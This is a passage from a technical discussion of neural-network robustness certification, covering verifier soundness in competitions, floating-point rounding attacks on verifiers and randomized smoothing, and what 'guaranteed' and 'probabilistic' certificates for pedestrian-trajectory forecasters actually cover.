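On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT's result deserves caution, because it proved only 35 of the CIFAR100 problems, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in an earlier edition of the benchmark, and the organisers later found its results unsound.

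Independently checkable proofs would be a stronger safeguard. The verifier would output each step of its proof, and a much smaller program would check the steps. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors that a verifier leaves out of its proofs. The attack first finds the direction in which a small change is most likely to alter the label, then goes to the edge of the certified radius and tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers there.

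For a digit classifier certified by bound propagation, the attack succeeded in up to 15% of cases when ordinary software measured the size of the change. It still succeeded, though less often, when Jin and colleagues used a safe upper limit on the true size. They recommend rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up throughout the calculation. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is unreliable because the error depends on the data and the network. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding on CPUs, but they do not say the same for GPUs.

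Small rounding differences can change how many proofs count as wrong. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the same answers twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of wrong answers rose from 7 to 58 with the tolerance, excluding those from SobolBox, a tool that draws conclusions from samples and is not claimed to be sound.

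Most rounding errors are too small to matter in a forecast, but they can matter in forecasting models with abrupt switches, such as those that link two pedestrians only when they are less than 3 m apart.

Low-precision arithmetic is a more serious concern. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 32 and 64 are about 0.03 apart. If a car used this format to store positions in metres from an origin 32 to 64 metres away, the spacing would be as large as TrajPAC's perturbation radius. Measuring positions from the pedestrian's current location avoids most of this error, but a proof for a high-precision network does not automatically cover its low-precision version.

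### False certificates from smoothing

Smoothing certificates can be false by chance. A car that computed a new certificate for one pedestrian ten times a second would compute 36,000 in an hour. If each had a failure probability of 0.001, up to 36 could be false on average.

The program can keep the probability of even one false certificate in that hour below 0.1% by lowering the failure probability for each certificate to about $2.8\times10^{-8}$. With 10,000 samples and a yes-or-no property, this reduces the largest possible radius only from $3.20\,\sigma$ to $2.92\,\sigma$. A false certificate due to chance is also easy to detect by drawing new samples, whereas a verifier with a software error will usually repeat the same false proof.

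Smoothing programs can contain systematic errors too, such as the missing correction for sampling error in the published median bounds. The theorem also requires each run to be independent of earlier runs, so if a recurrent forecaster keeps its hidden state between calls, the program must reset that state before each run.

#### Rounding and the overlap of noise

Rounding can undermine smoothing in a less obvious way. The theorem assumes that noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this assumption can fail on a computer. When a program adds noise to a number, rounding limits the possible results, and a classifier can use the pattern to detect the original number.

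Their classifier takes a noisy value $x$, subtracts $a$, adds $a$ again, and returns 1 if the result is exactly $x$. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, with $a=210/255$ and $\sigma=0.5$, it returned 1 for nearly all noisy copies of $a$ but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The usual procedure, with 100,000 samples, therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around $a$, even though the majority answer is different at 0, which is 0.82 away and so within that radius.

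Voráček and Hein used the same trick on images to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 for 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to obtain false certificates on a known test set. This error is much larger than those Jin and colleagues exploited in verifiers, but also much more contrived. For the ordinary classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, sound certificates were very similar to the usual ones.

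They also provide a procedure that accounts for rounding and adds almost no computing time if the inputs take a limited set of values, as image pixels do. Tracked positions are not limited in this way, but a car could round them to the nearest millimetre before adding noise. For a track with 18 coordinates, rounding both the observed and the perturbed track can increase the L2 distance between them by up to 4.2 mm. Subtracting this from the certified radius would preserve the guarantee and reduce a radius of 0.1 m by only about 4%.

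Voráček and Hein consider rounding in formal verifiers a solvable problem too, since developers can and often do include it in their bounds.

### "Guaranteed" and "probabilistic"

Bahari and colleagues describe smoothing as a guarantee and TrajPAC as probabilistic, although both rely on random samples. Jin and colleagues divide certification methods into exact, conservative and approximate, and class smoothing as approximate because its radii are sound only with high probability. Bound propagation is conservative because its radii may be too small but are never too large in exact arithmetic.

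The main difference is that only a PAC guarantee leaves out a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Reducing $\epsilon$ takes more samples, in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. For a lone pedestrian, TrajPAC's formula requires about 4,300 samples at $\epsilon=0.01$ and 43 million at $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. At the speed measured for Trajectron++, 43 million samples would take nearly ten days.

Even so, calling a result "guaranteed" without saying what the guarantee covers is an overstatement. In the TrajRS paper, Zhang and colleagues call for methods "ensuring the impregnability of the predictor against any attack" within a given radius. But their certificate covers only a majority of the noisy runs, not the path the program returns.

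Which forecaster a guarantee covers can matter more than the kind of probability it involves. A manufacturer that already uses the base forecaster in its cars learns nothing about that forecaster from a smoothing certificate, however high the confidence level. In the example with the 1 cm spike, a few hundred random samples would reveal the 5 m forecast, while a valid smoothing certificate would show a stable output of 0 m. If the manufacturer is willing to use the smoothed forecaster instead, smoothing gives stronger protection against deliberate attacks than a PAC test of the base forecaster. Only sound verification guarantees the base forecaster's behavior over the whole perturbation set, and nobody appears to have shown that it gives useful bounds for a modern forecaster.
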